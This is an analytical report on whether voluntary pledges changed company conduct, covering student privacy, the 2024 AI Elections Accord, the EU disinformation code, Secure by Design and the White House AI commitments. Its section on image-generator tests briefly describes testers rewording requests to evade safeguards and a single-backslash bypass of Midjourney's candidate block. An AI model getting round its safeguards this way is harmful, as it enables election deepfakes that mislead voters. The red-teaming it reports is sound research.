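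These rates are now old. Alomar, Reardon and colleagues report in *The Effect of Platform Policies on App Privacy Compliance* that the two main app stores have since made major improvements to their policies on children's apps. The FTC has also changed the obligations of the safe-harbour programmes, in amendments to the COPPA rule published in April 2025. According to the law firm Davis Polk, services covered by the rule had until April 2026 to comply. The amended rule requires the programmes to publish lists of their members, which should make it much easier to repeat the comparison with a complete sample.

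### The Student Privacy Pledge

Schools give education-technology companies students' records, which often include medical and disciplinary information. In October 2014 the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, and the Software & Information Industry Association launched a pledge for these companies. Signers promised not to sell students' personal information (Data Quality Campaign, 2014) or use it for behavioural advertising, to limit how long they kept it, and to maintain a comprehensive security programme. A 2020 revision covered more kinds of data and required signers to build privacy and security into the design of their products.

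The pledge relied on deception law for enforcement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Student Privacy Pledge* (2025) calls it "legally enforceable" and names the FTC and state attorneys general as the enforcers. The pledge had about 300 signers after two years and nearly 500 by the end, though *Edtech's 'Privacy Pledge' Is Going Away* (Mollenkamp, 2025) gives the total as more than 400.

Critics thought the pledge's wording was too weak to be worth enforcing. The digital-rights group EFF had helped found TRUSTe but then lost faith in self-regulation. Two years after the launch, it argued that loopholes prevented the pledge from protecting student data. Ferrari (2021), writing for EFF in *FPF's 2020 Student Privacy Pledge*, made the same objection to the revised version.

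When the Forum heard a complaint about a signer, it contacted the company and tried to get it to change any practice that broke the pledge. It could mark a signer as "under review" in the meantime, and remove it if that failed. Four cases illustrate how this worked:

- The College Board, which runs university entrance tests, came under review because some of its partners were passing on students' information. It changed its policies to forbid this, and the Forum restored its status.
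- Raptor Technologies, which sells safety software to schools, came under review after security researchers found about 4 million records in a store without a password. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) restored its status in March 2024.
- Illuminate Education lost its place in August 2022 after a breach. It was the first company that the Forum had ever removed, according to THE Journal's *Illuminate Education Booted from Student Privacy Pledge* (2022).
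- PowerSchool lost its place in 2025, also after a breach, because it did not answer the Forum's questions within 30 days.

The College Board case is the best evidence that the pledge changed a company's conduct. The Forum identified a practice, the company stopped it, and the Forum reported in its notice on the College Board that it had confirmed the change. But public criticism might have had the same result without a pledge.

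All four reviews started with outside reports or concerns, not with an inspection by the Forum. The pledge therefore gave the Forum little power to find problems nobody else had noticed. The Forum also depended on what companies chose to tell it. *FPF Drops Illuminate Education from Student Privacy Pledge* reports that Illuminate would not say whether it had encrypted all student information.

### Illuminate and PowerSchool

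Illuminate's software tracked students' grades, attendance and behaviour. In late December 2021 a hacker got into its network using the login of an employee who had left years earlier. The FTC says 10.1 million students were affected, and alleges that a contractor had warned Illuminate about its security almost two years before the breach. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* adds that a monitoring tool flagged more than forty suspicious events during the attack, but the tool could not send alerts and nobody read its logs.

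The Forum referred the case to the FTC and to the attorneys general of California and New York. In November 2025 those two states and Connecticut announced a $5.1 million settlement with Illuminate. The FTC finalised its own order in June 2026, according to EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026). The order requires the company to run a proper security programme and delete data it doesn't need, and bars it from misrepresenting its practices.

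The pledge played only a small part in these cases. California's complaint cites it in one paragraph, among several public statements that Illuminate had made about its security. Most of the state's claims rest on laws about student data, medical records and data security that would have applied even if Illuminate had never signed. The FTC's announcement refers to the company's own claims about protecting data and does not mention the pledge. Regulatory Oversight's *Key Takeaways From California, Connecticut, and New York's $5.1M Settlement* (2025) states that Illuminate was still claiming to comply with the pledge after the Forum had removed it, but California's complaint does not allege this.

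PowerSchool's breach, in December 2024, was larger, exposing data on 62.4 million students and 9.5 million teachers, according to Smalley's *Texas sues PowerSchool for breach exposing the data of students and teachers*. The company has acknowledged that it lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Removes PowerSchool from Student Privacy Pledge* says that such a failure could break the pledge's promise of a reasonable security programme.

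Texas sued PowerSchool in September 2025. The Texas Attorney General's *Plaintiff's Original Petition* lists PowerSchool's advertising of the pledge among the company's allegedly misleading statements. The web page it cites was still online in August 2025, months after the pledge had ended. Texas also alleges that PowerSchool said it was drafting a public plan to secure its products but had not published one by the time of the lawsuit.

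In July 2025, PowerSchool made new commitments to Canada's federal privacy commissioner. They allow the commissioner to request documents to check that the company is complying, and to seek further commitments after reviewing any new information (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2025).

### Why the pledge ended, and the missing comparison

The Forum retired the pledge on 25 April 2025. It explained that more than 40 states had passed student privacy laws, which included many of the pledge's principles and often went further. These laws apply to companies whether or not they signed. John Verdi of the Forum told Mollenkamp that the pledge was not designed for the problems AI raises. Signers remain legally bound by their promises for data they collected while they were members.

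GoGuardian, a signer that sells student-monitoring software, told Mollenkamp that it would keep following the pledge's requirements because they were standard industry practice. If that is true of most signers, the pledge was no longer making much difference by 2025. It may have done more in 2014, when many states had no such laws, or it may have helped shape the laws that replaced it. Either effect would have extended to companies that never signed.

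Neither the Future of Privacy Forum's account of the pledge's ten years nor the regulators' documents compare signers with education-technology companies that did not sign. Without that comparison, the two very large breaches among nearly 500 signers don't show whether signers had more or fewer breaches than non-signers.

### Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield

European law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries that protect it less well. From 2000, American companies could receive such data under the Safe Harbor agreement if they certified to the US Department of Commerce each year that they followed a set of privacy principles. Joining was voluntary, companies assessed their own compliance, and the FTC could treat a false certification as deception.

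Many companies claimed a certification they did not have. Galexia, an Australian consultancy, counted 206 false claims of membership in 2008, when there were 1,109 current members, and 427 in 2013, when there were 3,246. The number of false claims doubled, but the rate fell from about 19 to 13 per 100 members. Some of these companies had been certified and let their certification lapse, which may be carelessness more than fraud.

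The FTC brought about 40 cases under Safe Harbor. Most were about false or lapsed claims of membership, and in those the FTC did not allege that the company had misused anyone's data. The 2011 cases against Google, over its Buzz social network, and against Facebook were exceptions because they also concerned how the companies had treated users' information.

The European Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and its 2016 replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2020. Both rulings were based largely on the American government's access to data, so they are not evidence that members behaved badly. The FTC's Privacy Shield cases again mostly involved false claims of participation. In one, Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, continued to claim it was taking part after its certification had lapsed.

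Cases about false claims of certification are hard to use when comparing signers with non-signers, because the companies say they are certified but are not on the official list. If a researcher counts every company that claims certification as a signer, the signers' enforcement record will include dozens of cases that a non-signer could not have faced. Using the official list instead moves many of those cases to the non-signers and makes certification look protective.

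### Using enforcement records to judge conduct

The tests of websites and apps are better evidence about conduct than these legal cases. They give good reason not to treat a privacy seal as a sign of better practice when the issuer takes companies at their word. The evidence that stricter checks make a seal more reliable is suggestive at best, because it comes from only three failures among BBBOnLine's sites and two among the CARU and ESRB apps. Neither study measured the same companies before and after they joined, so neither can show whether joining made their practices better or worse.

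Enforcement actions are also too slow and too rare to fill that gap. Almost four and a half years passed between the breach at Illuminate and the FTC's final order. A study that counted enforcement actions in the three years after the breach would have missed all of the settlements. Officials scrutinize large companies most closely, such as PowerSchool, which says 18,000 school districts or individual schools use its services.

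A more informative study of the Student Privacy Pledge would start with the breach notices that state laws require companies to file, because those laws apply to both signers and non-signers. Researchers could match each signer with non-signers that held a similar number of student records, then compare how often each group had a breach before and after the signing date. They would have to identify signers from archived copies of the Forum's public list, which the Forum kept online only until 31 July 2025.

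## Did pledges on elections, disinformation and software security separate signers from others?

Signers are easier to compare with other companies on elections, disinformation and software security than on most other subjects of technology pledges, because much of the evidence is public. Anyone can test an image generator by typing in a request, without waiting years for a breach or a lawsuit. False posts on social networks and flaws in software also leave public traces, whether or not the company has signed a pledge.

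### The AI Elections Accord

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, technology companies promised to limit AI fakes in that year's elections. The conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* lists 27 signers, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Stability AI and Elon Musk's social network X. Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, and Musk's AI company, xAI, are not on the list.

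The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that fake the words or actions of candidates and election officials, or that mislead voters about when, where and how to vote. Signers agreed to eight steps, such as assessing their models for this risk, looking for fakes on their platforms and telling the public how they handle them. Much of the wording is cautious, with companies "seeking to detect" fakes and "working toward" attaching machine-readable labels "as appropriate". PBS carried a report suggesting that this vagueness had helped attract a varied group of signers. The accord excluded models meant mainly for business customers, and its commitments ran only "through 2024".

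*Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), an analysis by the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, examines what the signers disclosed. They had three chances to report: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update for the accord's website that September, and a request from the Center in December. About 85% of them responded to the senator, but fewer than half sent an update or answered the Center. Across the three requests, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments. Only ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded every time.

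The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) also scores compliance only for signers, and it accepts every claim as true. Companies that had not sent a report at all received 65.5% of the "not met" ratings. Those ratings may be too harsh. The overall ratings are generous because they use each company's best result from the three requests. In the Brennan Center's detailed ratings (2025), Amazon gets full marks for detecting fakes because of its letter to Warner, although it sent no update and did not mention detection when the Center wrote to it.

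### Tests of image generators

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, tested four image generators with the same 40 requests. Half asked for pictures of Joe Biden or Donald Trump in compromising situations, and half for pictures suggesting fraud or intimidation at the polls. The testers tried each request as written and then reworded it to get round the safeguards. They counted a failure if either attempt produced a realistic, misleading image.

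| Maker and tool | Signed the accord? | Failures, candidates | Failures, voting | Failures, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | No | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Microsoft (Image Creator) | Yes | 0% | 75% | 38% |
| Stability AI (DreamStudio) | Yes | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT Plus) | Yes | 0% | 55% | 28% |

The signers' tools together failed in 33% of tests, about half of Midjourney's rate. Nearly all of the difference comes from pictures of candidates, where the signers failed in 10% of tests. They failed in 57% of tests on voting, not far below Midjourney's rate. The accord's definition clearly covers a fake picture of Trump in a cell, but it may not cover one of ballots in a dumpster, which shows no candidate or official and doesn't misinform anyone about how to vote. The signers therefore did better mainly on the images their pledge clearly covered.

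The Center ran all its tests in February 2024, the month of the signing, which was too soon to show an effect of the pledge. When it looked up the companies' rules around the end of January, OpenAI and Microsoft already banned deceptive election content. The gap almost certainly predates the pledge, which makes it a selection effect. It is best used as a baseline for later tests.

The results for single companies are also hard to interpret. DreamStudio rarely refused a request, but it scored fairly well because many of its pictures contained obvious errors. With only one non-signer among the four companies, that company would come last a quarter of the time by chance.

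The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *AI election misinformation* (2024) reports a second round of tests, published in June, on pictures of six American and European politicians. Midjourney failed in 40% of them and ChatGPT in 3.3%. For Biden and Trump alone, Midjourney failed in 50%, compared with 65% in February. The requests differed between rounds, so the drop only hints at improvement. ChatGPT had already blocked every picture of a candidate in February, so even perfectly matched tests could not have shown that the accord made it safer.

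Midjourney had some reason to improve even though it hadn't signed. In early February 2024, before the accord, it was already considering a ban on pictures of Biden and Trump. It announced in March, shortly after the Center's first report, that it would block them. Users could still get round the block, in some cases by adding a single backslash to a request. The accord may have added to the pressure on Midjourney, a spillover effect, but the Center's criticism is at least as likely an explanation.

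By August, Midjourney was refusing more requests about politicians than Grok, the chatbot built into X, which had signed the accord. Brewster and Rubinson (2024), in *Grok AI's New Image Generator Is a Willing Misinformation Superspreader*, tested three image generators with 20 requests based on false news stories. Grok produced the false image in 16 cases, Midjourney in nine and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in two. Midjourney and DALL-E 3 refused all nine requests that named a politician, whereas Grok fulfilled six. The other eleven requests mostly concerned subjects outside the accord, such as athletes at the Olympics.

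The result of the comparison depends on whether Grok counts as a signer's product. X signed and offered Grok to its users, but xAI, which developed the chatbot, did not sign. The signers have both the best and the worst of the three tools if Grok is counted as theirs, and look clearly better than the non-signers if it isn't. X's pledge also covered the spread of fakes on its platform, and Business Insider reported that some of the AI-generated pictures of Trump and Kamala Harris had been viewed more than a million times there.

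In a longer study, *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) turned news headlines about eight politicians into 400 requests and sent them all to each of three generators every week from August to November 2024. The generators were from OpenAI and Stability AI, which had signed the accord, and StarryAI, an art-focused service that had not. Microsoft, also a signer, supported the project.

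OpenAI blocked 17% of the requests. It also rewrote requests before making a picture, and only 1% of the rewritten versions still named a politician, so the blocking rate greatly understates its safeguards. StarryAI didn't block or rewrite any requests. Stability AI blocked almost none until about two weeks before the election, when its blocking rate jumped to roughly 64% overall and 96% for requests about people on the presidential tickets. The restrictions ended about two weeks after the vote.

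Stability AI's change is the clearest sign in these tests that a signer altered its conduct after signing. But it came more than eight months after Munich, so for most of the campaign, a user asking for a picture of a named candidate would have found Stability AI about as permissive as StarryAI. Midjourney, which had signed nothing, announced its own restrictions much earlier, and an approaching election gives any company a reason to be careful.

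The study is a limited test of the accord for two reasons. Many of the requests described ordinary news scenes, such as a candidate giving a speech, so a low blocking rate doesn't mean that a generator produced many deceptive pictures. Greene and colleagues also used the interfaces that companies sell to software developers, which the accord's exclusion for business products may cover. StarryAI, a non-signer, offered the public a modified version of the open model from Stability AI, a signer, without adding safeguards. Comparing the two companies would not count that against Stability AI.

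### What remained by the 2026 midterms

The accord's commitments had expired almost two years before Americans voted in November 2026. Just Security saw the expiry as a chance to agree something more lasting, and criticised the accord for lacking concrete benchmarks. In letters in March 2026, Warner (2026) still counted the accord among "some of the only meaningful interventions" against manipulated media before the midterms, and asked companies for new commitments. According to MeriTalk, the recipients included non-signers such as Midjourney and xAI.

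Some signers continued their election work without the accord. In June, Bernard (2026) found in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that those three companies and Meta had published plans or updated their election pages. Microsoft, another signer, did not appear to have done either. Of the non-signers, xAI had no clear election policy, but the French developer Mistral had one. Signers were somewhat more likely to have a plan, though they are also larger and more exposed to criticism from Washington.

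Lawmakers thought that standards had slipped. *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta’s Rollback of Election Safeguards* (Graham, 2026) reports that 18 of them objected in August to Meta's weakening of its election safeguards. *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a similar warning in October. The day after that report, Senator Warner said of the promise to remove or label election fakes, "They have hugely failed at this". *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises* (Belmore, 2026) notes that he had written to 25 companies and was running for re-election at the time. He was judging the whole industry, and nobody appears to have repeated the 2024 tests on the same generators to check his claim.

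### The EU disinformation code

The European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation offers a rarer comparison, because a major signer left. Facebook, Google and Twitter joined the first version in 2018. A stronger version followed in June 2022 with 34 signers, including Meta, Google, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter. Its 44 commitments included cutting off advertising money for disinformation, labelling political adverts and working with fact-checkers. Each company chose which commitments to accept and reported on its own progress. Twitter, by then owned by Musk, withdrew in May 2023.

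The code also called for independent measurements of how much disinformation each platform carried. TrustLab, an American technology company, published a pilot study in September 2023 that covered Poland, Slovakia and Spain. It searched six platforms for keywords linked to known false stories and checked how many of the posts it found were false or misleading. Twitter had the highest share, at about 43%, and YouTube the lowest, at about 8%. These shares cover only the posts found by searching for disinformation, not everything on the platforms.

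The fact-checking organisation Science Feedback led a larger study, published in September 2025, that also covered France. It sampled posts on subjects that attract disinformation, such as health and the war in Ukraine, and weighted them by how many people had seen them.

| Platform | Signed the code in 2025? | Share of misinformation, approximate |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Yes | 20% |
| Facebook | Yes | 13% |
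| X | No | 11% |
| Instagram | Yes | 8% |
| YouTube | Yes | 8% |
| LinkedIn | Yes | 2% |

The signers' platforms average about 10%, so X was typical by this measure. The two studies used different methods, so the change in X's position doesn't show that it improved. But two signers' platforms did worse than X in 2025, which counts against concluding from the 2023 study that leaving the code made a platform worse. The differences among signers, from 2% to 20%, are much larger than the gap between X and the signers' average. Much of the variation among signers probably comes from what people use each platform for. LinkedIn users, for example, mostly post about work.

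The 2023 result also doesn't show how leaving affected Twitter. Musk had bought the company seven months before it withdrew, and had since cut its staff heavily and stopped enforcing its rules on false claims about COVID-19. In February 2023, while Twitter was still a signer, the European Commission criticised its progress report for lacking data and omitting its work with fact-checkers. Musk's policies could explain both the withdrawal and any increase in disinformation. TrustLab measured the platforms only once, so there is no figure from before the takeover for comparison.

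Signers and non-signers are harder to compare after August 2023, when the EU's Digital Services Act began requiring the largest platforms, including X, to assess and reduce the risks they pose to public debate, whether or not they signed the code. In July 2025 the code became a formal code of conduct under the Act. Joining is still voluntary, but a large platform can now cite its compliance as evidence that it is reducing those risks, and independent auditors must check each year whether it keeps the commitments it has accepted.

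Google told the Commission in January 2025, before the change took effect, that it would not accept the commitments to add fact-checks to its search results and YouTube videos. A company that narrows its promises in this way can still earn a good compliance score. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its paid checkmarks, its archive of adverts and its treatment of researchers who wanted data. X would have had the same legal duties in these areas if it had been a signer.

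### The Secure by Design pledge

In May 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched a pledge for companies that make business software. Sixty-eight companies signed at the start, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and Cisco, and the number later passed 250. Each promised to show measurable progress on seven goals within a year. CISA let the companies decide how to measure and report their progress, and set no penalty for failure.

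| Goal | How an outsider could compare signers with non-signers |
|---|---|
| More customers using multi-factor authentication | Check whether products require it; usage rates are usually private |
| Fewer default passwords | Test the products or read their manuals |
| Fewer flaws of at least one common type | Count them in the public register of flaws |
| More customers installing security updates | Scan the internet for outdated versions |
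| A published policy for people who report flaws | Read the company's website |
| Complete and prompt public records of flaws | Check the register for missing details |
| Better evidence for customers after a break-in | Compare which logs are included in the price |

Signers have reported real changes. Microsoft began requiring multi-factor authentication for administrators of its Azure cloud service in October 2024, and Google announced it would do the same for all Google Cloud users during 2025. Both steps protect customers who would not have turned the feature on themselves.

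Other improvements were under way before the pledge existed. Amazon announced in October 2023 that it would require multi-factor authentication for its customers' most powerful accounts. Microsoft agreed in July 2023 to give customers more security logs at no extra charge, after Chinese hackers broke into American officials' email. Someone comparing security practices before and after May 2024 could mistakenly credit the pledge with both changes.

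CISA did not publish a comparison with non-signers on any of the seven goals. Its catalogue of flaws that hackers have exploited covers both groups, but it is a poor substitute because, like other counts of incidents, it is weighted towards large companies, many of which signed. Some signers also joined after a bad year, so a simple count would make them look bad whatever effect the pledge had. For example, hackers were exploiting flaws in the remote-access software of Ivanti, one of the first signers, in January 2024, and they exploited another in the same product line a year later.

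The public register of flaws would allow a fairer test. The pledge asks signers to state the type of error behind each flaw and the exact products affected, and anyone can check a company's entries for both. Researchers could compare the share of complete entries for signers and similar non-signers in the years before and after May 2024, which would also show whether signers were already ahead. They would have to exclude details that CISA added, because the agency began filling gaps in companies' entries at about the time it launched the pledge. To test whether the software had become safer, they would need the number of exploited flaws per customer, but few software companies publish their customer numbers.

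## Did signers of the 2023 White House AI commitments keep them, and did others do less?

The commitments that the White House secured from AI companies in 2023 mostly concern work that outsiders cannot see, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Wang and colleagues scored only signers' compliance, and no other study has scored non-signers on the same commitments. The closest thing to a comparison is an index of how much AI developers disclose.

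### What the companies promised

Seven companies signed the commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments were to last until laws on the same subjects came into force, and they remained in effect after the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI.

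The table lists the eight commitments with the signers' average compliance scores from Wang and colleagues.

| Commitment | What signers promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts try to make models do harm, for example by helping with weapons or hacking | 35% |
| Information sharing | Tell governments and other companies about risks | 53% |
| Weight security | Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work | 23% |
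| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | 34% |
| Watermarking | Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish models' abilities, limits, suitable uses and risks | 64% |
| Research on social risks | Study harms such as bias, and protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Society's challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and teach people about AI | 35% |

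The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A smaller company could have signed it without taking on any obligations for models no better than GPT-4. When the second group joined, the White House changed the text to cover models more powerful than the company's own best, so a smaller company's next improvement was covered even if it was still well behind the leaders.

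### How the signers scored

Wang and colleagues took their 30 yes-or-no indicators from the commitments' wording and gathered public evidence on all 16 companies up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Vague wording caused many of the disagreements. For instance, a promise to protect children could mean blocking abusive images or monitoring how young children use chatbots.

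Companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. These figures are from the results section of the version published in October 2025. The averages in the abstracts range from 52% to 54%.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 22.9% in the published results and 17% in the abstract. The averages differ because Palantir has full marks in the longer version's detailed table but zero in the text. Among the other companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three available points, Amazon and Google each earned one, and the rest earned none.

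A zero for security is particularly hard to interpret, since a company may have good reason not to describe its defences. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company earned each of the three points, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. Later evidence suggests that some companies that scored zero had defences they had not disclosed. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that eight of 13 AI developers described how they protect their best model's weights. They attribute the improvement on the earlier result to new disclosures companies made in response to the index.

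Other scores are too generous. Half of the signers got full marks for watermarking because they make no audio or image models, so the promise did not apply to them. Excluding watermarking, the overall average would be about 47%. All 16 companies also got a point for belonging to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute, and another for reporting what their models can do, which also helps market the models. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

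Some companies judged themselves even more generously. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting security flaws but did not say that they covered its AI systems.

### Early signers and Frontier Model Forum members

July signers had a higher average than September signers (69.0% against 44.6%). The gap was larger between the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of the most advanced AI, and the other ten signers (74.4% against 40.7%).

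Comparing July signers with later signers is nearly the same as comparing Forum members with the other companies, because the July group consisted of the Forum's six members and Inflection. Inflection scored 36.7%, below the September average, so signing early went with a high score only among Forum members. Membership itself earned some points, since the Forum is a place to share information about risks. Leaving out the two indicators that most directly reward such sharing would narrow the gap between members and the rest only from about 34 points to 30.

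The Forum may have helped its members keep their promises, and it has published technical reports partly for that purpose. But its members include some of the world's largest technology companies and the best-funded AI start-ups, which can afford safety teams and staff to write up their work. The commitments also suited their business better. Wang and colleagues point out that a promise to guard model weights makes little sense for a signer that mostly doesn't develop models.

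The study also has no baseline from before the pledge. Its automated searches covered evidence from the beginning of 2023, about six months before anyone signed. A company that hired outside red-teamers in March 2023 and never changed its practice would get the same points as one that hired them because of the pledge.

### Two reviews after one year

According to Wang and colleagues, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signers in 2024 what they had done about each commitment, and all but Inflection replied. The magazine found a similar mix of strong and weak areas, with more evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research than on sharing information, rewarding outside reports and publishing results. It relied on brief replies from the companies and, like the later study, did not include non-signers.

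Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* examined the quality of the work more closely. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told the publication that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report flaws, but their schemes excluded "jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. OpenAI's scheme excluded all problems with its models. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI both points for third-party reporting, so either OpenAI had widened its scheme by the end of 2024 or the scoring was lenient.

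The two sources' findings are more similar on red-teaming. Stein-Perlman found no sign that Microsoft or Meta tested whether a model could copy itself, a risk named in the commitments. Meta replied that it tested for related hacking abilities. In the later study, only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for covering all the named risks.

Full marks for red-teaming do not show that a company tested its models thoroughly. OpenAI got all three points, but Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the company had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into a single week. Wang and colleagues excluded press reports and leaks so that every company would be judged on what it had chosen to publish, which means their method can also miss careless work.

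### Did non-signers disclose less?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from the data used to train a model to how people use it. The latest edition, from December 2025, covers six companies that signed the White House commitments and seven that did not. The compliance study borrowed the index's method and shares two of its authors, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, so the two are not fully independent.

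The signers are IBM (95), Anthropic (46), Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35) and Meta (31), and they average 47.8. The non-signers are Writer (72), AI21 Labs (66), DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), Mistral (18), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14), and they average 34.6. IBM accounts for most of the signers' lead. Writer and AI21 Labs, two non-signers that sell AI to businesses, disclose more than every signer except IBM.

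| Companies compared | Signers' average | Non-signers' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 47.8 | 34.6 | +13.3 |
| Without IBM | 38.4 | 34.6 | +3.8 |
| American companies | 47.8 | 33.3 | +14.5 |
| Companies selling mainly to businesses | 67.0 | 69.0 | −2.0 |
| Companies that wrote their own report | 48.2 | 69.0 | −20.8 |
| Companies whose report the index team wrote | 46.0 | 20.8 | +25.2 |

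The gap could easily be due to chance. If six of the 13 companies were labelled "signer" at random, they would lead by at least as much about 18% of the time.

The index invited companies to report on themselves, and wrote the reports for six that did not. Companies that wrote their own scored about twice as high, partly because they could disclose information that no outsider would have found. Five of the six signers wrote their own, but only two of the seven non-signers did, so the overall gap between the groups depends heavily on who took part. Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports, the non-signers scored higher. This does not prove that non-signers are more transparent, because the sample is small and agreeing to write a report is itself a sign of openness.

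The index also leaves out many signers. Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined Wan and colleagues' request to take part, and Stability AI did not reply. If these companies disclose less than the signers that were scored, the signers' average is too high. Among companies that had not submitted a report, the index scored five non-signers but only one signer, Anthropic. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of invited companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

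Some of the non-signers are also poor comparisons. Alibaba and DeepSeek are Chinese, and the White House was very unlikely to invite them to sign. Midjourney makes images, whereas the other companies' models in the index produce text. Mistral and xAI did not sign the White House commitments but signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, so they made voluntary pledges too.

### The subjects the pledge covered

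Total scores mix subjects that the commitments covered with others that they barely touched. The next table shows the index's average results for five subjects, of which only the first three are close to what signers promised.

| Subject | Signers | Signers without IBM | Non-signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks and how the company tests for them | 50% | 40% | 17% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 57% | 52% | 20% |
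| Monitoring after release | 60% | 51% | 29% |
| Sources of training data | 36% | 23% | 26% |
| Computing power used | 24% | 9% | 27% |

Signers disclosed far more than non-signers about risks and safeguards, even when IBM is excluded, but not about training data or computing power. Three of the six signers (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published risk test results when they released their model, compared with one of the seven non-signers (AI21 Labs). Four signers named the outside parties they had hired to assess risks, and AI21 Labs was the only non-signer to do so. Four other non-signers, Alibaba, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, scored zero on the entire risk category.

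This is the best evidence in the index that signers behave differently from others, and it is what one would expect if the pledge had worked. But Wan and colleagues offer another explanation for a similar pattern in the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include every signer in the index except IBM. Large developers have the staff to write policies about safety and use, and they keep the details of how they build their models secret from competitors. Such companies would score well on the first three subjects and poorly on the last two even without a pledge.

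In 2025 the European Union published a newer pledge, a code of practice that AI developers can sign to show how they will comply with its AI law. Its signers averaged 11.2 points more than non-signers in the index, counting xAI as a signer although it signed only part of the code. Wan and colleagues believe the code came too late to affect how much companies disclosed. If so, the gap must be almost entirely a selection effect, and it is nearly as large as the 13.3-point gap for the White House commitments. The two lists of signers overlap heavily, with five companies on both, so the same differences between companies may explain both gaps.

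### Changes since 2023

Only six companies appear in all three editions of the index, and AI21 Labs is the only non-signer among them. Its score rose by 41 points between 2023 and 2025. The five signers' scores rose by an average of less than one point, because gains at Amazon (27), Anthropic (10) and Google (1) barely outweighed losses at OpenAI (13) and Meta (23).

These figures do not give a credible estimate of how signing affected transparency. A difference-in-differences calculation would attribute a drop of about 41 points to signing, but the comparison group is a single company that started from a low score of 25, and only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same throughout. The first edition also came out in October 2023, three months after these five companies had signed, so it cannot serve as a baseline. The figures do show that a company can become more secretive after signing.

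Two signers also fell short on reporting after the compliance study's cut-off. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4, and that Google was significantly late with the documents for Gemini 2.5. Meta's total transparency score fell from 60 to 31 between 2024 and 2025. But the score of Mistral, which had not signed, fell further over the same year, from 55 to 18, after its flagship changed from an openly available model to a closed one.

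## Did signers of the 2024 Seoul commitments publish and keep safety frameworks when others did not?

The commitments that AI companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 are easier to check than the White House ones, because each signer promised to publish a safety framework by a set date. Anyone can look for those frameworks, and for similar ones from companies that didn't sign.

### What the signers promised

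According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, explain how the company would keep risks below them, and state what it would do if a model reached one. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Signers also promised to be open about how they were carrying out these commitments, except where openness would increase the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

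The commitments leave companies a lot of freedom. Companies choose their own thresholds, although these should be clear enough to tell whether a model has crossed them. They may change their approach later if they publicly explain why. The commitments also cover only "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a smaller developer could argue that most of the commitments do not yet apply to its models.

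### Who published a framework

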